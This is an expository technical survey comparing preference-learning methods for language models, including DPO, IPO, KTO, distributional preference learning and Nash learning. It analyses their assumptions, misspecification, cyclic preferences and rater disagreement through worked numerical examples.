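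The first experiments, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters, favoured DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so about 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On a dialogue task, the researchers found no setting at which an existing PPO-trained model did better than Pythia-2.8B, a language model without preference training, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

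The cleanest test in "Direct Preference Optimization" used a known reward. The policy was trained to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the reward and the preferences. Over 22 training runs with various methods, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO was trained on the true reward instead of a learned one. In theory, no policy can achieve more reward at a given distance than one that optimises the true reward exactly, so the result shows that PPO was well below the optimum. This is evidence that DPO was easier to optimise in 2023, but not evidence about human bias, since a program made the choices.

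### When the two routes agree

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality, because every Bradley–Terry reward function has a policy that matches it up to the harmless shift for each prompt. But the network may not be able to represent that policy. Language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one response's probability changes many others.

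Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and perfect optimisation, the outcome of preference learning depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy can represent the ideal policy.

| | Reward model flexible enough | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy flexible enough | Both routes reach the ideal policy | DPO does at least as well, sometimes better |
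| Policy too limited | The reward-model route does at least as well, sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both have the same limits |

If the reward model is good but the policy network is limited, reinforcement learning can find the best policy available to that network. DPO looks for the policy whose implied scores best fit the choices, which may not be the best one. If the reward model is the weak part, training it loses information that DPO would keep.

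Another argument is that the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy writes one word at a time, so its probabilities for each word have to reflect how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. Suppose raters care only whether a calculation ends in the correct figure. A reward model has to check the figure, while the policy has to favour, from the first line, words that tend to lead to it. This may be why a small reward model can be good enough to train a large policy, as in the work of Ouyang and colleagues.

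The same difference affects how much data each route needs. Shi and colleagues construct a two-word task in which the reward for the first word depends on only k out of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are 69 and 1,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the reward model's advantage, because it assumes a fitting procedure that searches for the best small set of features, which takes a lot of computation. The error bound for the less demanding procedure shrinks only like 1/√n, and for the dataset sizes at which the limit on DPO holds, it is no better than DPO's.

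The experiments are small but agree with the theory. They use GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. Reinforcement learning with the true scorer as its reward model beat DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO won when the whole policy could be trained but the reward model's training was restricted. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models recovered the preferences better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

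Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's early win over PPO on film reviews to PPO's weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also lost when it used the true reward.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO is a misspecified estimator when the policy can't represent the true scores, meaning that the truth lies outside the set of answers DPO can give. DPO then finds the implied scores that best fit the choices among those the policy can represent. The fit weights each pair of responses by how often raters compared it, so the result depends on which pairs the developer collected.

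In their example, a policy chooses among three answers, a best one worth 3, a good one worth 2 and a poor one worth 1. It starts by giving each a probability of one third, so the average value of its answers is 2. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probabilities are proportional to e^−θ for the best answer, e^θ for the good one and 1 for the poor one. Making the good answer more likely therefore makes the best one less likely.

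Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the good answer and the poor one. Raters prefer the good answer, so DPO raises θ until the implied gap matches their choices. With β at 10, θ ends at 0.1. The good answer's probability rises to 37%, the best answer's falls to 30%, and the average value falls to 1.97. The policy gets worse even though the raters are unbiased and the comparisons are plentiful. Reinforcement learning with the true scores would have moved θ to about −0.05 and raised the average value to 2.02. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if most of the comparisons had been between the best answer and the good one.

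Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implied score of each response in the training data. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express, and a penalty keeps them from accounting for anything that would have changed the direction of reinforcement learning. In the example, AuxDPO adds 1.5 to the scores of both the best and the good answer. This accounts for much of raters' preference for those two over the poor answer, so θ is free to fit the gap between the best and the good answer and settles at −0.05, the value reinforcement learning would have given it.

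Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset with AI labels, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These are large differences for a change to the loss, but the experiments compare AuxDPO only with other direct methods, so they don't show that it matches a well-run reward-model pipeline. The theory also applies only to policies that stay very close to the reference policy, which means a large β, and it assumes that reinforcement learning has a perfectly accurate reward model.

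*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates three sources of error in DPO: too little data, a network that can't represent the best scores, and preferences that no set of scores could represent. Collecting more comparisons helps with the first and using a larger network helps with the second, but neither fixes cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

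### Old data and new behaviour

The two approaches also differ when the policy drifts away from the responses that raters compared. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset. If that dataset contains no answers that admit uncertainty, the loss has no term for such answers, and their probability changes only as a side effect of changes to the probabilities of other answers.

According to a theoretical result by Song and colleagues, reported by Raheja and Pochhi, DPO and similar methods can be guaranteed to reach the best policy only if their data covers the responses of every policy that training might produce. Reinforcement learning only needs data that covers the best policy's responses, because it samples from the policy as it changes and can measure the divergence on the policy's own responses. Good coverage isn't enough to ensure that DPO succeeds, however. In the three-answer example of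 Gopalan and colleagues, DPO fails even though the reference policy covers every answer equally.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses DPO without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model is true. It finds that DPO moves the reference policy towards responses that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Those frequencies depend on how the developer assembled the pairs, so DPO and a reward model can lead to very different policies.

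One remedy is online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs and somebody labels them. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. But they also construct a case in which the policy is so limited that fresh data doesn't help, even with a carefully designed method for choosing pairs.

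Reinforcement learning can be called "online" because it trains on new responses, but their scores may come from a reward model trained on old comparisons. Only new labels add information about what people prefer. If those labels come from raters with the same biases, they improve the coverage of the data without making it more accurate about value.

### IPO: when one answer always wins

When one answer wins every comparison, a larger score gap always fits the data better, so DPO pushes the policy without limit. No value of β prevents this, because the target is still infinite after multiplying by β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes the result as overfitting to the preferences while ignoring the KL penalty. Unanimous comparisons are common because many pairs have only one label.

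Identity preference optimisation (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, changes what the policy maximises. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the general objective behind it:

maximise: average of Ψ(chance that π's response beats a comparison response) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Ψ can be any function that never decreases. If Ψ converts a probability into log-odds, the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF and DPO. IPO uses the identity function, so the policy maximises the probability that its response is preferred. That probability can't exceed 1, which limits how strongly any response can influence the policy.

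The resulting loss, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it, is

loss = ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) − 1/2 )²

In DPO, a wider gap in implied scores always lowers the loss for a given comparison. Here the loss is lowest when the gap is one half, and it rises beyond that. (Raheja and Pochhi print the target as 1, which has the same effect as halving β.) If a share p of raters choose B over A, the average loss is lowest when the log of B's odds against A has changed by (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares this with DPO for β = 0.1.

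| Share choosing B | Change in log-odds of writing B, DPO | Change in log-odds of writing B, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO drops the strong form of the unbiased-choice assumption. It optimises the win rate itself, so the log-odds don't have to be proportional to value. As a result, it treats a slightly better answer the same as a vastly better one if everybody notices the difference, since both win every time. IPO still needs the weak form, because if the agreeable answer wins 57.4% of comparisons, IPO also makes the policy more likely to produce it.

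IPO's fixed target can leave the policy still favouring the response that raters reject. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the margin has to be large enough to overcome the reference policy's initial preference. In the earlier example, poem A was initially about 22,000 times as likely as B. With β at 0.1, IPO reduces that factor only to about 150, even when every rater picks B. Like DPO, IPO also doesn't control absolute probabilities, so both poems can become less likely together.

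*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that IPO avoided DPO's overfitting in a synthetic experiment with a few fixed options. It also notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to an algorithm for Nash learning, which doesn't assume a single score.

### KTO: one answer and one label

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses to prompts, each labelled good or bad, instead of pairwise comparisons, so a thumbs-up button can supply the data.

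The loss function borrows from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people decide under risk. In prospect theory, as *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) summarises it, people value an outcome relative to a reference point, such as what they had before. In standard theory, they value the outcome by itself, such as having £1,000. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people are loss averse, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and that each further pound gained or lost matters less.

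KTO puts the policy's log-ratio, r = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), in the place of money. The reference point z is an estimate of the current KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The value of a response is then

- for a response with a good label: λ_good × σ(β(r − z))
- for a response with a bad label: λ_bad × σ(β(z − r))

and training maximises the average value. A good response counts as a gain to the extent that the policy has raised its probability by more than the average. The weights λ_good and λ_bad set how much each kind of label counts. If λ_bad is larger, the loss is loss averse. If they are equal, it still has a reference point and still flattens at the extremes, but it has no loss aversion.

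The flattening of KTO's value function changes which labels matter most. In DPO, labels that contradict the current scores have the strongest effect. If a label contradicts them by 5 points, DPO's predicted probability for the actual choice is 0.7%, and the slope of its loss is 0.99, close to the maximum. With a weight of 1, the slope of KTO's value function is only 0.007, so the label has almost no effect. This helps if the label was a misclick, but it loses valuable information if the label came from the only expert who spotted a dangerous error.

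*KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of methods trained on comparisons, although a single label carries less information than a comparison. *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO to improve factual accuracy, describes its separate treatment of good and bad labels as robust when one kind greatly outnumbers the other. But a harsh rater and a generous rater may give the same answer different labels, a problem that comparisons were meant to avoid. KTO can't adjust for this difference between raters because its reference point comes from the policy.

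### Does loss aversion in the loss correct a bias?

*KTO* suggests in its conclusion that such losses work partly "because they reflect human biases in decision-making". Reflecting a bias and correcting it have opposite effects on the trained system.

Suppose a medical answer gives a user 3 units of useful information and 2 units of needless alarm. Its net value is 1, so it is worth having. A rater who counts losses double would value it at 3 − 4 = −1 and label it bad. To correct for this, a developer would need a model of how the rater got from value to label, and would have to halve the weight the rater gave the alarm. That requires knowing how much of the reaction was gain and how much was loss, which a single label doesn't record.

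KTO has no such step. Setting λ_bad to 2 doubles the downward push from every bad label, including the one on this useful answer. The loss function then adds loss aversion to a label that already reflects the rater's.

Copying raters' loss aversion isn't always a mistake, because it may be part of what the model should learn. Many patients would rather miss a benefit than suffer an equal harm, and a medical assistant arguably should respect that. If so, the rater's label has no bias to remove. The same weighting would be an error if the rater had reacted only to wording, for example by rejecting a treatment described as having "10% mortality" but accepting the same treatment described as having "90% survival".

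KTO also may not copy human loss aversion in any exact sense. Its gains and losses are changes in a response's log-probability, which raters never experience, and developers choose its weights without measuring anyone's loss aversion. KTO's good results may come from the flat ends of its curve, which limit the damage from wrong labels whether or not people are loss averse.

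## When no single score fits: cycles and disagreement between people

Every method so far gives each response one score, either from a reward model or implied by the policy. Human choices can follow patterns that no set of such scores reproduces. The choices may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Raters may also want different things, so that a score fitted to all their choices doesn't describe any one rater's preferences.

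### Choices that go round in a circle

Suppose raters choose poem A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. No set of scores can match all three majorities.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same score. Training adjusts each poem's score until its predicted wins match its actual wins. A wins 60% of the time against B and 40% against C, which averages 50%, and B and C also average 50%. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, so they already match. The loss is convex, which here means that no other scores fit as well, except those that add the same amount to all three. The model therefore represents three 60–40 preferences as ties, and training on its scores does not change the policy.

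If the developer collects the pairs unevenly, the fitted model ranks the options. Suppose that out of every ten comparisons, eight are between A and B, and one is between each of the other two pairs. A then scores about 0.33 more than B, with C halfway between them. The model wrongly predicts that A beats C, and its ranking comes from how often the developer sampled each pair.

### How often people are intransitive

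The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the classic demonstration of cyclic choices in 1969. He offered people a series of gambles in which each step down in the prize came with a slightly better chance of winning it. People tended to take the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, where the difference in chance was hard to see, but they switched to the safer gamble when they compared the two ends of the series, where the difference was obvious. However, Tversky had selected the eight participants in the main experiment from a group of 18 because they seemed prone to this pattern in a preliminary session.

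Pooled choices can also form a cycle when every rater is consistent. Suppose 20% of raters rank the poems A, B, C, another 20% rank them B, C, A, and another 20% rank them C, A, B. The remaining 40% have no preference and pick at random. Then 40% of raters favour A over B, and half of the undecided raters pick A, so A is chosen over B 60% of the time. B is chosen over C, and C over A, at the same rate. This is Condorcet's paradox, known in voting theory since the 18th century.

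The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues built a test around this possibility. Their mixture model, which *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies to single patients, assumes that every choice comes from some consistent ranking but that the ranking can vary. For any three options it requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

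The 60% cycle gives 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below the limit of 1, so it passes the mixture test. A cycle with three equal majorities fails only when each exceeds two thirds. Tversky's criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, requires only that the majority choices fit a single ranking, and the 60% cycle fails it. If people instead choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 60%, the majority choices fit a single ranking, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, so they fail the mixture test. Passing either test therefore doesn't imply passing the other (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*).

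In 2011 Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined the evidence, including Tversky's. According to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, they concluded that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised a brain study for sorting people by an "index of intransitivity" that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using the two tests above.

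Simple counts also suggest that cycles are uncommon. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared their own motives in pairs and could call two motives equally important. About 60% of them never violated transitivity, and the average violation rate was 4%. Answering at random would have given about 52%, since 14 of the 27 possible answer patterns for three motives are intransitive. A few students were far less consistent, with rates up to 55%.

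Recent measurements on language-model answers use models as the judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found an intransitivity rate of 10.8% when Llama 3 8B compared answers from two preference datasets. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models on their own choices among items from Quora and found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the cycles came from position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. Without the six most position-biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models could recover consistent orderings from choices that looked cyclic when pooled.

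Neither these results nor the usual data can show how often people's comparisons of model answers form cycles. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several responses at a time, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. When each response appears in only one comparison, no three responses are all compared with one another, so the data can't reveal a cycle either. Evidence on other kinds of choice suggests that differences in what raters want are a more likely problem than cycles.

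### A large benefit to a few people

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

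To put made-up numbers on it, suppose that mentioning the grant is worth +4 to 25% of users and −1 to the other 75%, compared with leaving it out. The average is +0.25, so if the training should serve average benefit, the chatbot should mention the grant. Suppose also that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The users who benefit pick the answer with the grant 98.2% of the time, and the others pick it 26.9% of the time:

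0.25 × 0.982 + 0.75 × 0.269 = 0.447

The better answer wins only about 45% of comparisons, and its fitted score is 0.21 lower than that of the answer that omits the grant. If the reference policy mentions the grant half the time and β is 0.1, training reduces that share to 11%, whereas training on the true average would have raised it to 92%.

The grant loses because each person gets only one vote per comparison, however much they would benefit. If the benefit to low-income students were 40 instead of 4, the average would rise to +9.25, but the grant would still win only 45% of the time. The share of low-income users matters much more. Mentioning the grant is better on average once they make up more than 20% of users, but it doesn't win most comparisons until they reach about 32%, so the score has the wrong sign between those two shares.

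All these users report their preferences sincerely, and none is mistaken about what helps them. The weak form of the unbiased-choice assumption still fails, because the option with the higher average value loses more often than it wins.

Average benefit is a debatable standard. It requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for the average on technical grounds in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's scores gives the same ranking for every set of scores consistent with the choices. Maximising the worst-off user's score, for example, depends on where each user's scale starts, which comparisons don't reveal. Among weighted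 sums, only the plain average treats everyone equally.

### Why pooled choices behave like a Borda count

Income in this example is hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the preference model. The most obvious case is the rater's identity. Others are the rater's instructions, their mood, and the day of the week.

When no single score fits people's pairwise choices, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in 18th-century France. Under that rule, a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival lower.

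The proof uses the balance condition from the poem example. When training ends, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If X has a higher score than Y, the model gives X a better chance than Y against every opponent, so X's predicted total is higher, and its actual total must be too. The proof doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, which explains why the fit in the strange poem example followed the overall share of wins even though it contradicted one of the majorities. DPO's implied scores rank responses the same way, and IPO's explicit objective is the Borda count.

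Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda order matches the order of average value when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Advice about the Pell Grant does not meet this condition because people disagree about it far more than about most other advice.

An answer that nobody especially wants can also get the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, against 1 for the medium one, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it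 beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

The mix of responses being compared also affects the result. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user disagree about which of two responses is better, and both find a third response mediocre. When the third response's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, the top two swap places in the learned ranking. This happens even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

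Shirali and colleagues also looked for this effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the shares giving each of four answers. The Borda count ranked the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average score. A moderate shift in how often each answer appeared as a rival changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question from many, and the scores come from a model of the survey answers, so the example shows that such reversals can occur with realistic opinions but not how often they do.

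Borda's rule also rewards strategic voting. A rater who wants A to get the top score can vote against A's strongest rival in every comparison, even when the rival is clearly the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF gives raters the same incentive.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a distribution of scores. One version learns an average μ and a spread σ for each response. When a rater picks A over B, the loss is

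−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given number. Another version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The spread stays wide for responses that people disagree about, even with unlimited comparisons, so it does not measure how little data there is. The model can learn the spread because disagreement affects the win rates. Suppose the college chatbot could also add a tip worth +2 to everybody or a distraction worth −2. The answer mentioning the grant would win 26% of the time against the tip, 45% against the plain answer and 80% against the distraction. An answer that everyone valued at 0 would win 12%, 50% and 88% of the time against the same three. The grant answer's win rate rises less as its opponents get worse, and the model can fit this only by giving that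 answer a wider spread.

To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' averages. The rest comes from hidden context. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others chose the more harmless one. For the version of the model with an average and a spread, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed that the labels followed two standards, even though the model was not told which standard each label followed.

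They then collected pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe answer and a harmful one. The table shows how often each preference model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with human raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Preference model | Training labels | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
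|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious version scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so an answer that is helpful but harmful gets a low score. All of the improvement comes from this caution, since the categorical model without it did worse than the standard one. The cautious version's agreement on helpfulness was also two points lower than the standard model's. The experiment tested only the preference models, not a chatbot trained on them.

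Caution would make the college chatbot worse. Mentioning the grant mildly annoys most people but greatly benefits others, and a cautious policy would omit it because such a policy gives more weight to the low end of the distribution. Whether to avoid or seek out an answer that divides people depends on what they disagree about, and the spread alone doesn't show that.

### What single comparisons can't reveal

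A wide spread also doesn't show which people prefer which option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair.

The college example shows why. In one population, the grant is worth +4 to a quarter of users and −1 to the rest. In another, every user agrees that it is worth −0.21. The answer that mentions the grant wins 44.7% of comparisons in both, so a dataset with one comparison of these two answers per person would look the same. Yet the chatbot should mention the grant only in the first population.

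Two answers from the same person would help. If each user judged the pair twice, with the second judgment independent of the first, users in the divided population would repeat their choice 70% of the time. In the uniform population they would do so 51% of the time, hardly more than chance. (Real people may remember their first answer, so a developer would do better to use two different comparisons that bear on the same question.)

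Shirali and colleagues build a correction to DPO on this idea. It requires each comparison to be paired with another by the same rater, but no other information about that rater. The correction is only approximate. An exact one is possible if every type of user labels every pair, but its loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no exact loss for direct training can use the other pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type would use all the data, but would require more training and storage.

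### Nash learning: a preference model with no score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses pairwise choices to train a preference model that doesn't score each response separately. The model reads both responses together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it doesn't derive this chance from two separate scores, it can predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the ideal case, its predictions also don't depend on which pairs the developer collected most often, because it learns the win rate of each pair separately.

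Without scores, "the policy with the highest average score" no longer means anything. Munos and colleagues look instead for a policy that no rival beats on average:

maximise over π: the lowest value, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching policies. In the 60% cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each poem a third of the time wins exactly half the time against any other policy, so it solves the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls this solution a von Neumann winner, and it corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

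In the training method, Nash-MD, the policy generates one response, and a blend of the current policy and the reference policy generates another. The preference model estimates the chance that the first response wins. The reward for reinforcement learning is this chance minus the usual penalty for straying. In a simplified setting without neural networks, Munos and colleagues prove that the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Some older methods converge only if one averages all the past policies, which would require storing many copies of a language model.

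The researchers argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than RLHF does. In their example, each of three groups cares about only one pair of answers and is indifferent between the others. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, answer 1 scores slightly higher than the others, and RLHF without a penalty always writes it. Nash learning writes the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. This contrast depends on leaving out the penalty. The scores are so close that, with β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes each answer equally often, RLHF would write them about 45%, 23% and 32% of the time.

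In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the judge was another language model, PaLM 2 Large, rather than a person. It chose the best version of Nash-MD over an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. A version trained only against the starting model beat the baseline just 15% of the time, so the choice of training opponent mattered a great deal. Munos and colleagues say the test was not meant to show which approach is better, partly because the two used different preference models.

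Comparing every pair separately takes a lot of work when there are many candidate responses. The General Preference Model avoids this by giving each response a list of numbers and calculating the result of any comparison from the two responses' lists. In its simplest form, each response is a point on a circle and beats the responses less than half a turn ahead of it. Three poems spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle. People could easily prefer a fourth poem to each of these three, but no point on the circle would let it beat them all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists allow such a winner in some cases, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that rules one out. They solve this by adding an ordinary score to the circular part.

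The gains from doing so are small. With Gemma 2B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of preference models, was 1.23 percentage points higher. This fits the evidence that cycles are uncommon, though much of the benchmark involves telling a correct answer from wrong ones, where cycles shouldn't arise.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that Nash learning is unnecessarily pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible rival, although no user is trying to beat it. Their method starts from one response and repeatedly moves to another with a probability that depends on how strongly people prefer it to the current one. They prove that both approaches give the same policy as RLHF when the choices fit a single score, and nearly the same policy when the cyclic part is small. If people's choices are mostly transitive,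 cycles may therefore make little difference to which policy each method gives. Disagreement between people can still make the methods differ, because it affects the scores even without cycles.

### How much average benefit each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly pooled choices can mislead each method. Each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

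P(user picks A over B) = σ( κ × (value of A − value of B) )

The steepness of choice, κ, is larger when a user picks the better response more reliably. A method's distortion is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves, for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average value.

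For Nash learning, the distortion is exactly

D = (κ/2) × (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. RLHF and DPO have the same distortion as each other in this analysis. If the policy can move as far from the reference policy as it likes, their distortion is at most D², and for large κ it is at least about κ.

| κ | User picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO, with no limit on straying |
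|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | at most 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | at most 25 |

So the guarantees get worse as users become more reliable. If people always pick the better response, their choices are the same whether it is slightly better or far better. When people sometimes make mistakes, they make more of them on close pairs, so the error rate across many people helps show how strong their preferences are. When κ is small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line over the relevant range, so the average of people's choice probabilities closely follows the average of their values.

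D measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. It is the slope of the curve at its centre, where small preferences lie, divided by its average slope out to the largest possible preference. A small benefit to many people therefore counts for up to D times as much, per unit of value, as a large benefit to a few. In the worst population for Nash learning, an extreme version of the college example, a minority gains a lot from one response and everyone else gains a little from all the others. Gölz and colleagues set the sizes of the groups so that every comparison splits 50–50. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can identify the valuable response, so none can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning.

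RLHF and DPO can do much worse when the policy has to stay near the reference policy, because their distortion can then grow exponentially with κ. For example, let κ be 4.6 and suppose 95% of users value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 5% value only B, at 1. A beats C in 5.1% of comparisons, and B beats C in 5.9% because the minority strongly prefers B. If C appears in the data 100 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C dominate the fit and B gets a higher score than A. Suppose also that the reference policy hardly ever writes C, so the new policy can't write it often. RLHF then shifts away from A, which has an average value of 0.21, and towards B, which has an average value of 0.05. Nash learning would favour A, because A beats B directly about 70% of the time.

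This example depends on training data that looks very different from what the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF's distortion can still grow exponentially when the reference policy generates the pairs. If the developer chooses which responses to pair instead of drawing each one independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. They raise the same concern about public leaderboards that rank chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit, because the leaderboards show new and highly ranked models more often.

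The bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't predict the loss in a typical one. They also apply to one prompt at a time and assume that the policy can represent any distribution of responses. The ratio also depends on where zero is set, since adding the same positive amount to every value would bring the ratio closer to 1.

Nash learning has a better guarantee than RLHF, but without a penalty it also always omits the Pell Grant in the college example. With κ at 4, the example corresponds to low-income students valuing the answer that mentions the grant at 1 and the answer that omits it at 0, while the others value them at 0 and 0.25. Mentioning the grant has the higher average value, 0.25 compared with 0.19, but Nash learning omits it because omission wins 55% of comparisons. It therefore gets 75% of the highest possible average, which is above its guarantee of about 48%.

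### Does dropping the score remove bias?

A pairwise preference model predicts whatever raters choose. In the earlier example, the agreeable answer wins 57.4% of comparisons because raters like agreement, and a perfect pairwise model predicts that figure. Nash learning without a penalty then produces a policy that always gives the agreeable answer. With the penalty weight β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the learned policy gives the agreeable answer 68% of the time.

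Dropping the score can preserve errors that a score would average out. The cycle in Tversky's gambles probably came from people ignoring small differences in the odds, rather than from a considered preference for each gamble over the next. Position bias can also create cycles. If a rater always picks the answer on the left, and A is shown to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, the choices form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry fit to a balanced cycle gives the answers equal scores. A pairwise model reproduces the cycle as though it were a real preference, and a policy trained on that model learns to exploit the cycle.

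Distributional preference learning can detect some biases, because it responds to anything that divides raters. If half the raters favor agreeable answers and the other half don't, those answers will have a wider spread of scores, though the spread doesn't show which half is judging well. If every rater favors them equally, the bias raises their average score and there is no disagreement to detect.

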